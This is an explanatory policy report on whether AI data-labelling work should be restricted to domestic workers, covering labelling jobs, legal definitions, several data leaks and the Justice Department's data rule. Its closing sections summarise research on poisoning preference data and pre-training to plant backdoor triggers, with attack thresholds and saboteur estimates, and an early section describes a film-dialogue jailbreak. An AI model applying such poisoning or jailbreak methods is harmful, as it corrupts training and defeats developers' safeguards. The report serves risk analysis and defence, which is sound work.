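# Nationality and residency requirements for AI data workers: the case for and against domestic-only labour

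## What AI data workers do and what a domestic-only rule would require

Companies pay AI data workers to produce, label, rank or check the data used to train or test an AI model. The workers' judgements affect which answers a chatbot gives, what it refuses, and which faults its developer finds before release. Much of the work happens far from the developer's headquarters, often through several layers of contractors.

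A domestic-only rule requires AI data work to go to a country's citizens, its permanent residents or people located there. Most of the law and evidence relevant to such rules is American.

### From the worker's screen to the trained model

AI data workers label objects in photos, transcribe speech, rate chatbot answers and trace tumour boundaries in medical scans, according to Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026). Others create the data themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes a project that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage for an unnamed client. Ranking answers, labelling harmful text and deliberately attacking a model affect a chatbot's behaviour most directly, and the results of each are incorporated into the model in different ways.

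A worker might see a question about combining two medicines, followed by two draft answers from a chatbot. Answer A is fluent but omits a known interaction that Answer B mentions. The worker picks B and perhaps adds a line of explanation. The developer then receives a record of the question, the two answers and the choice, along with thousands of similar records.

The developer first uses these records to train a separate model, known as a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. *Feeding the machine* describes how this worked for ChatGPT. Contractors rated answers, a second model learned to predict what people would like, and ChatGPT earned a reward whenever that prediction was favourable. In the usual version, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%,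 a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. When a worker's choice differs from the prediction, training adjusts the scores towards that choice. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each worker's choice is one of many that shape the reward model, which then scores answers that no person has read.

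Some newer data work involves writing the standards used to judge an AI's answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Developers want these lists because a computer can check whether code runs but has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a still larger product, simulated workplaces where AI agents practise jobs. For one evaluation suite, 256 professionals with an average of almost 13 years' experience each spent five to ten days building imaginary firms with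 internal files and working software.

Safety labelling means marking prompts or answers as harmful or acceptable. *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) cites a *TIME* investigation of Kenyan workers who labelled 150 to 250 passages of graphic text in each nine-hour shift to train ChatGPT's content filters. If a worker marks a passage as sexual violence, the developer uses that label, with many others, to train a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to a given category and is usually far smaller than the chatbot. The developer then places the classifier between the user and the chatbot as a safety filter, which blocks a new message or withholds the reply if the estimate passes a threshold, say 0.8. The developer sets the threshold and writes the labelling instructions, but in doubtful cases what counts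 as "sexual violence" depends on what the workers marked. The developer can also use the same labels to teach the chatbot to refuse, by showing it harmful requests with a refusal as the preferred answer.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. A worker might ask how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, receive a refusal, and then ask for the same steps as dialogue in a heist film. If the model complies, the worker saves the conversation and notes the kind of harm and the trick that worked. The developer can write the reply the model should have given and train on that, add the conversation to the safety filter's examples, or hold it back to test the next version. The red-teamer reads whatever the model produces, which hardly matters for most subjects. But Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a pre-release test of a model's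 knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or of hacking, could disclose legally controlled information to whoever runs the test.

### Developers, vendors and workers

Katya found her job through a LinkedIn advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which led her to the website of Mercor. Mercor is a data vendor, meaning it recruits data workers and sells their output to AI developers. She signed a contract, accepted a background check and agreed to put monitoring software on her computer. 凤凰网 reports that nobody told her whose model she was training; managers spoke only of "the client".

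Chains like this are common. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Some are outsourcing companies whose staff work shifts in offices, while others are online platforms where people take on tasks from home. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) traces one office-based chain, in which a worker in Nairobi was on the night shift in April 2026 for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. Sama's software recorded her attendance, and Meta's own system tracked her productivity. A vendor may also pass work to a subcontractor, in which case a condition in the developer's contract binds the workers only if every contract below it includes the same condition.

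Secrecy makes that harder for workers to confirm. They often sign non-disclosure agreements when they accept a task, according to Tech Policy Press, which reports that gig workers in Africa helped the U.S. military without knowing it. The vendor Appen was one of several suppliers to a secret military unit called Big Safari.

In late 2026 the vendors that matter most to developers of advanced chatbots include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake, all American. Scale AI was long the best known, and its customers included OpenAI and Google. After Meta bought 49% of it, some customers began to doubt its neutrality and look elsewhere, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary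 of reporting by The Information. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build general-purpose models. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that the company now contracts with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade model answers. Turing, Invisible, Appen, Telus, Sama and Toloka also sell data work.

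Nobody has a full count of where the workers are. Brown University describes a map by the undergraduate Cunyan Ma that links 13 labelling companies and 141 of their customers to worker sites in 31 countries. Ma does not present it as comprehensive, and it uses vendors' delivery centres as a proxy for workers' locations, so it will tend to miss people who work from home. Ma names Kenya, Indonesia and Colombia as typical destinations for outsourced labelling, but Surge AI has described most of its workforce as living in English-speaking countries in North America and Europe. Pay also varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for some attorneys. The Kenyan safety labellers earned less than $2 an hour. A domestic-only rule covering all data work would end the job of a labeller in Nairobi but change little for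 an American lawyer in Ohio who grades legal memos.

### Five meanings of "domestic"

A rule requiring "domestic" workers could define the term by citizenship, U.S.-person status, physical location, security clearance, or the vendor's place of incorporation. A location test would admit an Indian engineer who lives in Texas on a work visa and exclude a U.S. citizen who lives in Manila, while a citizenship test would do the opposite.

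| Condition | Indian engineer in Texas | U.S. citizen in Manila |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizenship | Fails | Passes |
| U.S. person, under military export rules | Fails | Passes |
| U.S. person, under the Justice Department's data rule | Passes | Passes |
| Physical location in the United States | Passes | Fails |
| U.S. security clearance | Fails, with rare exceptions | Fails unless already cleared |
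| Vendor incorporated in the United States | Irrelevant to the worker | Irrelevant to the worker |

Citizenship is the simplest condition, but it is severe because it excludes a green card holder who has lived in Texas for thirty years as well as an engineer who arrived last spring.

The term "U.S. person" covers more than citizens. Under the military export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), it includes any individual who is a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category in immigration law. University of Arizona's *Who or what is considered a U.S. Person?* explains that this means citizens, green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum. Every other individual is a foreign person, including people on study and work visas, according to University of Washington's *Foreign Person*. The engineer is therefore a foreign person despite living and working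 in Texas, and the citizen in Manila remains a U.S. person. E-mailing the citizen a controlled file would still be an export, because the civilian export statute, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform*, covers any transmission of a controlled item out of the country. Showing the engineer controlled technology in Texas would also be an export, known as a deemed export.

The phrase also changes meaning from law to law. That same civilian statute defines "foreign person" much as the military rules do, but its definition of "United States person" includes "any person in the United States", so the engineer is both. The Justice Department's rule on sales of personal data, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), also counts anyone in the country as a U.S. person, including, in one of its examples, a citizen of a country of concern.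 A country of concern is a state that a law names as an adversary; this rule names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A contract clause that specifies "U.S. persons only" without citing a definition could therefore admit or exclude the engineer, and perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in the same position.

A location condition would reverse the results of a citizenship condition. The engineer would qualify, but the American in Manila would not, and neither would an American who logs in from Toronto for a week. Workers also already have reasons to evade a location condition. Okolo and Tano note that some African workers use virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, to get around prejudice against African labour.

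A security clearance is a government's decision that a particular person may see classified information. In the United States, an agency or approved contractor must sponsor the applicant, and non-citizens can get only limited access, in unusual cases. A US citizen living in Manila could apply with a sponsor, but citizenship alone would not give her a clearance. Most Americans don't have a clearance, so a rule requiring one would exclude them as well.

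A vendor's place of incorporation does not restrict who its workers are or where they live. Sama can send a task from San Francisco to Nairobi. Sapien, as Hovde describes it, has its headquarters in San Francisco and employs labellers throughout the world, particularly in China. Incorporation also does not determine who owns the vendor. Under the Justice Department's rule, a subsidiary organised under U.S. law is a U.S. person even if a Chinese parent company owns all of it. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, examined Mindrift, a subsidiary of the formerly Russian-owned Toloka, in an industry whose workers live all over the world. Such a company could be incorporated in one country, owned from a second and staffed in a third.

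### The arguments for and against

One security concern is that data workers learn about unreleased models and could tamper with them. Hovde, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns of stolen trade secrets and of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data so that the model learns a fault. She is concerned about firms controlled by a rival state and does not ask for a ban on foreign workers. Whether a single foreign labeller poses a similar risk needs separate evidence, since a labeller may see only one task at a time. Just Security argues that individual contacts and conduct indicate risk better than nationality does, and that excluding foreigners would drive talent to competitors. That argument is about salaried staff at AI developers and applies less easily to thousands of short-term contractors, whom a vendor may hire on a Sunday evening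 with 45 minutes' notice, as Mercor did with Katya.

The economic case for a domestic-only rule, like the case for "buy national" laws on other goods, is that spending at home supports jobs and wages at home. But domestic labour costs more, and workers elsewhere would lose out. Okolo and Tano severely criticise how the industry treats African workers, but they call for fair pay, labour standards and unions where the workers live, since many local economies there cannot offer full employment. Hovde adds a strategic objection. If Indian vendors keep growing, she would rather the United States were a more important customer to them than China, because a large customer can press for better security.

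Arguments about quality start from local knowledge. Okolo and Tano observe that slang, symbolism and sarcasm differ between cultures, and that workers who know a place catch meanings others miss. An American developer could cite this in favour of American labellers for an American product, but the same reasoning favours foreign labellers when the product has foreign users. Many of the conversations that Katya graded on her second project seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. A citizens-only rule would have barred most people who share those users' first languages from judging the replies.

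### Rules that already exist

The United States appears to have no general domestic-only rule for data work, either in force or before Congress. It is less clear whether other countries have one. The closest equivalent may be in China, where, according to Hovde, AI companies can face government restrictions requiring them to use data processed on the mainland. These restrictions govern where the data is processed, and they do not apply to every company.

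American limits apply to particular kinds of technology, data and contract. Export control law restricts foreign persons' access to controlled information, whatever their job. For two weeks in June 2026, the Commerce Department applied that law to whole AI models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's. Just Security cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of U.S. developers from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

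The Justice Department's rule could directly affect some data work. If a U.S. company hires a contractor living in China and gives that person access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk, the Federal Register text calls this a restricted transaction, which has to meet federal security requirements. Sending a large batch of patients' scans to Chengdu for labelling could count as one. The rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so it would not cover ranking two chatbot answers about French cooking.

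Proposals to restrict whom data vendors sell to are separate from proposals to restrict whom they hire, although the two often appear in the same debates. Dagher wants the government to stop American vendors selling training data to Chinese developers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to enter that market through a new Asian office. Dagher's proposal would still let a Chinese citizen in California label data for an American company. A domestic-only rule might end that person's job while allowing the vendor to sell the dataset to Chinese developers.

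## What data workers can see and how it has leaked

What a data worker could leak depends on the job. A worker who labels cars in street footage may see where a stranger parked, while one who ranks chatbot answers may learn a good deal about an unreleased model but nothing about any real person.

### What each job exposes

| Work | Personal data | Material from the developer | What an outsider could learn from it |
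|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images, video, audio or scans | Often a lot, such as faces, homes and medical images | Labelling instructions | Who appears in the material, and what the product should recognise |
| Safety labelling | Some, if the text comes from real users | Definitions of forbidden content | Where the filter draws its lines |
| Ranking answers | Some, if the conversations come from real users | Grading guidelines and answers from a model that may be unreleased | How good the next model is, and at what |
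| Writing questions and grading standards | Little | Project brief and sample tasks | Which skills the developer is paying to improve |
| Red-teaming | Little | An unreleased model, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Which tricks work, and any dangerous answers |

The instructions can reveal more than the tasks do. Developers pay to fix what their models do badly, so a long guide to grading tax advice suggests that the developer's current model is weak on tax. A single worker usually sees only part of a project, and vendors often hide the client's name, as Mercor did with Katya. Project managers know more because they have the full instructions and the results from hundreds of workers. The vendor's servers hold the most, since they store many clients' projects and the workers' own records.

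Data workers do not normally have access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A worker who ranks a model's answers types into a web page, and the developer's servers run the model and send back only the answer. She could photograph the answers, and someone who collected enough of them could train an imitation of the model, but a few hundred from one worker would not help much. She normally cannot see the developer's code or most of its other training data either.

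### Flock's annotators in the Philippines

Flock, an Atlanta company, makes cameras that record the licence plate, colour and model of passing vehicles, and police can search the records nationwide. The network has more than 120,000 cameras and makes more than 20 billion scans a month, according to *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that people in the Philippines were classifying some of the footage. Flock found workers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers.

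The story came out because Flock accidentally exposed its training materials and an online panel that tracked the annotators' work, and several people tipped off 404 Media. In *AI Surveillance Startup Caught Using Sweatshop Workers to Monitor US Residents*, Wilkins lists tasks including sorting vehicles by make and colour, transcribing plates and labelling audio of car crashes. It is unclear where all the footage came from, but screenshots in the materials showed plates from New York, Florida, New Jersey, Michigan and California.

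A requirement that annotators work in the United States would have kept the footage away from workers in the Philippines, but it would not have stopped Flock from leaving the panel open to strangers. Cropping the images tightly to the plate would have been a cheaper way to protect drivers. A worker has to see a plate to transcribe it, but she doesn't need the street, the time or the driver's face, and without those details a plate reveals little about anyone's movements.

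Flock's contracts give it some room to use customers' data in this way. The city of Berkeley's Police Accountability Board examined one, and *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) describes a permanent, worldwide licence for Flock to use "Anonymized Data" in developing its products. The board objected that plate scans with times and locations are easy to trace back to people. The licence probably doesn't cover footage in which the plate is legible, since a legible plate is hardly anonymous.

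The safeguards that Flock has since announced mostly concern police. Gioino (2026) reports in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* that Flock now stores data for a week by default instead of 30 days, and that officers must give a case code to search it. Neither change affects who labels the footage. Flock's website assured customers that nobody from the company was "accessing or monitoring your footage", but another 404 Media report found that Flock had opened cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, including one in a children's gymnastics room, to demonstrate its product. That case involved no overseas annotators, and Flock agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations.

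Berkeley came closest to acting on the Philippine work. In April 2026 the city's Commission on Labor asked the council, in *Public Safety Technology (Flock Safety contract)*, to pause its use of Flock. The commission objected to low pay and weak labour protections but did not raise the security of the footage, so better-paid Filipino annotators might have satisfied it. On 7 May the council voted five to four to extend the contract anyway, according to Gokhale's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract but rejects drones, surveillance expansion* (2026). The extension lasts a year and costs $200,000, according to KTVU's *Berkeley renews Flock but blocks significant expansion of network*.

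Other cities have dropped Flock for reasons that have little to do with annotators. Tempe and Cave Creek, in Arizona, ended their contracts on 26 August 2026. Tempe's mayor cited the risk of misuse. Cave Creek's officials were worried about other American police forces searching the town's data, and said they could not guarantee residents' privacy once it left the town's jurisdiction. DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras, counted more than 90 cities that had moved to cancel or reject Flock contracts by then.

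The Philippine workers have been a minor point in Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into Flock in August 2026. In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, Hawley (2026) gives the workers as an example of why people worry about data going abroad, but the body of his letter to the company focuses on police misuse, false matches and the sale of data. In September he extended the inquiry to three competitors, Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) describes bills that would ban federal agencies from using such cameras or require warrants for the data, but no provisions that would limit where annotators work.

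### Scale AI, Mercor and Meta's glasses

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports a total of 85 documents with thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. Documents like these show what a laboratory is trying to improve. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, which raises the possibility of data poisoning by outsiders. The documents would have been just as public if all of Scale's workers had been American.

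The Mercor breach began further from the workers, in LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. In early 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in the library. The code harvested login credentials from companies that installed it, and Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A second gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said the stolen material might also include clients' datasets and details of their secret projects.

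TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. Contractors sued, and one suit alleges that Mercor accumulated background checks and other vetting data and shared them with partners in violation of federal rules, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A citizenship test for workers would not have prevented the breach, which came through a poisoned software library. It might have made the breach worse, because a vendor that has to prove its workers' citizenship may keep copies of their passports.

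In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that Sama's annotators in Nairobi were reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data* quotes passages in which workers described people undressing and having sex in clips that seemed to come from Western homes. Some recordings showed bank details. One worker thought the people in the recordings could not have known they were recording.

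Accounts differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune (2026) reported that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. But The Decoder points out that the glasses' AI assistant has to process speech, images and sometimes video to work, that users cannot switch this off, and that Meta's terms allow it to share the data with third parties. Bystanders had no setting to change. Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit accused Meta of quietly sending footage to workers overseas and later widened the suit to cover bystanders, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

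Meta ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened inquiries. If Meta had employed annotators in Ohio, they would have watched the same footage. Some wearers might mind that less, but others might mind it more because an American annotator is more likely to recognise a neighbour. Meta could have reduced the harm in either country by filtering out nudity before anyone saw the clips, or by asking wearers plainly whether strangers could watch.

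A domestic-only rule based on location would therefore have changed who saw the footage at Flock and Meta, but not the causes of the Scale AI and Mercor exposures. These cases are a poor guide to espionage, though, because we know about them only after journalists found the open documents, hackers advertised their theft, and annotators in Nairobi chose to talk. A labeller who quietly sent screenshots to a foreign intelligence service would probably not appear in a list of known leaks.

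### The Justice Department's data security rule

One federal rule already limits foreign access to Americans' data with that danger in mind. The Justice Department's rule on sensitive personal data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025 and covers some labelling contracts. Cooley (2025), a law firm, sets out four questions, and the rule applies only if the answer to all of them is yes:

1. Is a U.S. person involved?
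2. Is the transaction data brokerage, or a vendor, employment or investment agreement?
3. Does it involve government-related data, or Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk?
4. Would it give a country of concern, or a "covered person", access to that data?

A labelling contract will usually pass the second question, because paying a company to label data is a vendor agreement and paying an individual can be an employment agreement. Most of the world fails the fourth question, because it applies only to covered persons. A covered person is, broadly, a foreigner who lives mainly in a country of concern or works for its government or a company tied to it, such a company itself, or anyone the Attorney General designates. Neither Kenya nor the Philippines is a country of concern, so the rule would not ordinarily have reached Sama's or Flock's annotators.

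Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen who lives in Nairobi and works for a Kenyan company is normally outside the category, and one who lives in California counts as a U.S. person. An Indian citizen who lives in Shanghai is a covered person.

The rule also sets minimum amounts for most data. It covers human genomes from more than 100 Americans, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints from more than 1,000, health or financial records from more than 10,000, and precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. Companies must count over the previous twelve months, so they can't avoid a threshold by splitting a dataset into small batches. Removing names doesn't exempt the data either. Some government-related data, such as precise locations within certain sensitive areas, is covered in any amount.

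Suppose an American company wants a firm in Chengdu to trace tumours in scans from 12,000 patients. The contract is a restricted transaction because the scans are health data, the number of patients is over the threshold and the firm is a covered person. Under the regulation, republished by CustomsMobile as *Authorization to conduct restricted transactions*, the American company may not knowingly go ahead unless it meets the government's security requirements. With scans from 8,000 patients and no other such data, the same contract would fall below the threshold.

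The security requirements, set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), include controls on the company's systems and measures that protect the data itself, such as masking or encryption. In an example in the regulation, also on CustomsMobile, a company uses data-level measures to reduce the risk that a covered person could access the data. The company must also investigate its contractors, commission audits and file certain reports, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A labeller might be able to trace a tumour under these conditions, because they don't need to know whose it is. Labelling faces for a recognition system would be much harder, because hiding the face would make the task impossible.

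The rules are stricter for bulk genomic data. One example in the US federal regulations (eCFR) describes an American company whose global IT team could access such data. The company may not employ covered persons on that team, whatever security measures it uses.

Human feedback work could come under the rule if it used a large set of real users' conversations about their illnesses. A developer who sent those conversations to workers in a country of concern would need to count how many Americans the set included.

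The rule also applies when the labellers' direct employer is American. If Sapien, a San Francisco vendor with many labellers in China, gave them bulk health data, Sapien itself would have to comply, even if its client was an American company that didn't know the labellers were in China. Enforcement depends on someone finding out where the labellers are.

### The case for keeping workers within legal reach

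Vendors caused some of the worst exposures, but supporters of a location rule still have a good argument, because legal action is easier against a domestic worker. If a labeller in Ohio copies footage of a neighbour's bathroom, the client can ask a local court for an injunction, police can get a warrant for his laptop, prosecutors can charge him, and the neighbour can sue him. If the labeller is abroad, most of those steps need help from a foreign court or ministry, which may take months or refuse. A freelancer hired through an online marketplace may have closed the account by then. The threat of punishment also deters leaks, and a worker who knows he will never face an American court has less reason to keep his promises.

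Contracts and inspections protect data less well when the workers are abroad. A non-disclosure agreement protects a developer only if someone can enforce it, and suing a person who earns $2 an hour in another country is rarely worth the lawyer's fee. American inspectors can visit an annotation office in Texas and check whether workers take phones to their desks, but they would need permission to do the same in Nairobi. If a foreign vendor hands work to a subcontractor, an American court may struggle to obtain the records that show who received it.

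Foreign governments are the most serious concern. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. An honest labeller in Chengdu who has passed every background check may still be unable to refuse an order to hand over what is on her screen, and background checks cannot predict such orders. The Pentagon had similar worries about foreign engineers working on its cloud systems. A location test addresses this risk better than a citizenship test, because Chinese police can reach an American who labels data in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen in California, although they may be able to reach her relatives.

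Some legislators have tried to secure this legal reach without restricting who may do the work. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Requirements for State Contracts* (2026), a bill on plate-reader data, would require vendors to store the data in Connecticut and accept the state's courts and law. The state's attorney general could seek injunctions against violators. The bill would also forbid vendors to let anyone except the contracting agency see the data without a warrant or court order. Read literally, that would exclude freelance annotators in Hartford as well as in the Philippines.

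Jurisdiction over people who misuse data is of little use until someone notices the misuse. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged a police officer with searching Flock's records for his girlfriend's plate 124 times. They could charge him because he was within their jurisdiction, but the system's audit had missed the searches, and a private citizen discovered them. More than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches of the city of Mountain View's plate data. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, this went on for more than a year because nobody was reviewing the access logs.

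American companies can also limit what American courts can award. Flock's contract with Berkeley capped its liability at the previous year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme. An American court can hear a case against a company that hired annotators abroad, as the suit over Meta's glasses shows. It can order Meta to change its practices or pay damages, but it would have much more trouble recovering a clip from a phone in Nairobi.

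The argument that a foreign government could compel access to data is also much stronger for some countries than for others. It is a good reason to keep bulk medical scans out of Chengdu. It is a weaker reason to exclude Kenya, whose regulator opened an inquiry into Meta's glasses, and it would not justify barring a labeller in Toronto.

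## How much damage a dishonest labeller can do

A data worker can harm a developer without leaking anything, by deliberately mislabelling data that the developer then trains on. The damage depends mostly on how many labels the worker controls and whether anyone else labels the same items.

### Weaker models and hidden faults

False labels scattered at random make a model a little worse at everything. Suppose 88% of people prefer answer B to answer A, so the reward model scores B about two points higher. If saboteurs reverse 5% of all choices at random, B wins about 84% of the recorded comparisons and leads by about 1.7 points. The chatbot still learns to write answers like B. The reward model would score A higher only if the saboteurs reversed more than half of the labels. Long before that, the developer would notice that the model's scores contradicted comparisons the developer trusted.

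The same number of false labels does more harm if they all concern one subject. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 reversed labels are 1% of the total, but they might be most of the comparisons about one medicine. The reward model would then learn to rank answers about that medicine wrongly and nearly all others correctly, and its average accuracy would barely change. Likewise, if a worker marks one kind of threat as acceptable, a safety filter may let similar threats through while still catching the rest.

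A backdoor is even harder to notice. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a particular word or phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted, such as answering a request it should refuse. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to include it.

### Experiments with false rankings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports an early experiment that simulated a worker who wanted a chatbot to obey harmful requests whenever a secret word appeared. The experiment used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published. Falsely ranking 212 of these comparisons (0.5%) cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on inputs containing the word from 73% to about 43%. Its accuracy stayed near 74% on inputs without the word, so an ordinary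 test would have shown nothing wrong.

The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The fault carried over from the reward model only when about 5% of the rankings, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, were false. Only 3% was needed if the fault concerned a single topic or if the developer ran the final stage of training twice. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, and their set-up already favoured the attacker because the same worker wrote the question and ranked the answers, and nobody checked the work.

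Many developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 22 models, altering 3% of the comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen brand, politician or political issue. On average, this raised the rate of such mentions by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer. The simulated attacker could also rewrite the winning answers, which a worker who only ranks answers cannot do.

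False comparisons can also teach a model an opinion. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make two models criticise AI when it came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. Both models learned to favour the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. They also criticised AI more often in response to prompts outside the training data, while still improving on an ordinary benchmark.

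Policy papers may quote much lower thresholds. *SAFER* (2025), for example, cites one experiment that planted a fault by poisoning 0.5% of comparisons and another that manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of labels. The difference is partly due to which labels the attacker falsifies. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) compared false labels placed at random with ones selected for their effect. With 1% of labels false, the selected ones moved its measure of harm in one model by 3.59 points, and the random ones moved it by 0.08. Rando and Tramèr had found little benefit from choosing the most harmful conversations, so the advantage seems to depend on the method of selection. A worker who receives tasks one at a time can't select from the whole dataset anyway.

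Ordinary users, as well as paid workers, can submit false ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a user who can only write prompts and rate the replies. A few hundred ratings were enough to make models with 7 billion parameters repeat invented facts or write less secure code, while their scores on a general test barely changed. A developer that trains on its users' ratings would remain vulnerable to this even if every paid worker were a citizen.

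### Planted documents and written examples

The figure cited most often in debates about data poisoning is 250 documents. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The study concerns pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016%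 of the training text.

This doesn't mean that 250 bad labels would break a chatbot, because whoever plants a document chooses every word of it, whereas a worker who ranks two answers only chooses between texts that someone else wrote. Some evidence also suggests that the share of false rankings matters more than the number. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a theoretical result that the number of false rankings an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. If so, collecting more rankings gives a developer some protection.

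People who write example answers are closer to someone who plants documents. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training, in which a model learns from examples of good replies and refusals. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of poisoned examples remained about as effective. They point out that developers often get this kind of data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, but add that there is less research on how practical this would be.

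Their study did not test whether a fault planted in pre-training survives realistic later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a fault can survive in models with up to 4 billion parameters. All of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

### How much one worker or a small group could reach

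A saboteur who labels 150 comparisons a day could falsify 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, or 1%, in about seven days. Falsifying 5%, the share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's chatbots, would take about 33 days. One person could do either if each comparison goes to a single worker and nobody checks the results.

Majority voting makes it much harder for dishonest workers to corrupt the labels. Suppose that three workers, assigned at random, judge each comparison, and that a share p of all workers collude. The colluders decide the result if they cast at least two of the three votes. They cast exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so they decide the result with probability 3p² − 2p³.

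| Share of workers who collude | False results with one worker per item | With a majority of three | With a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

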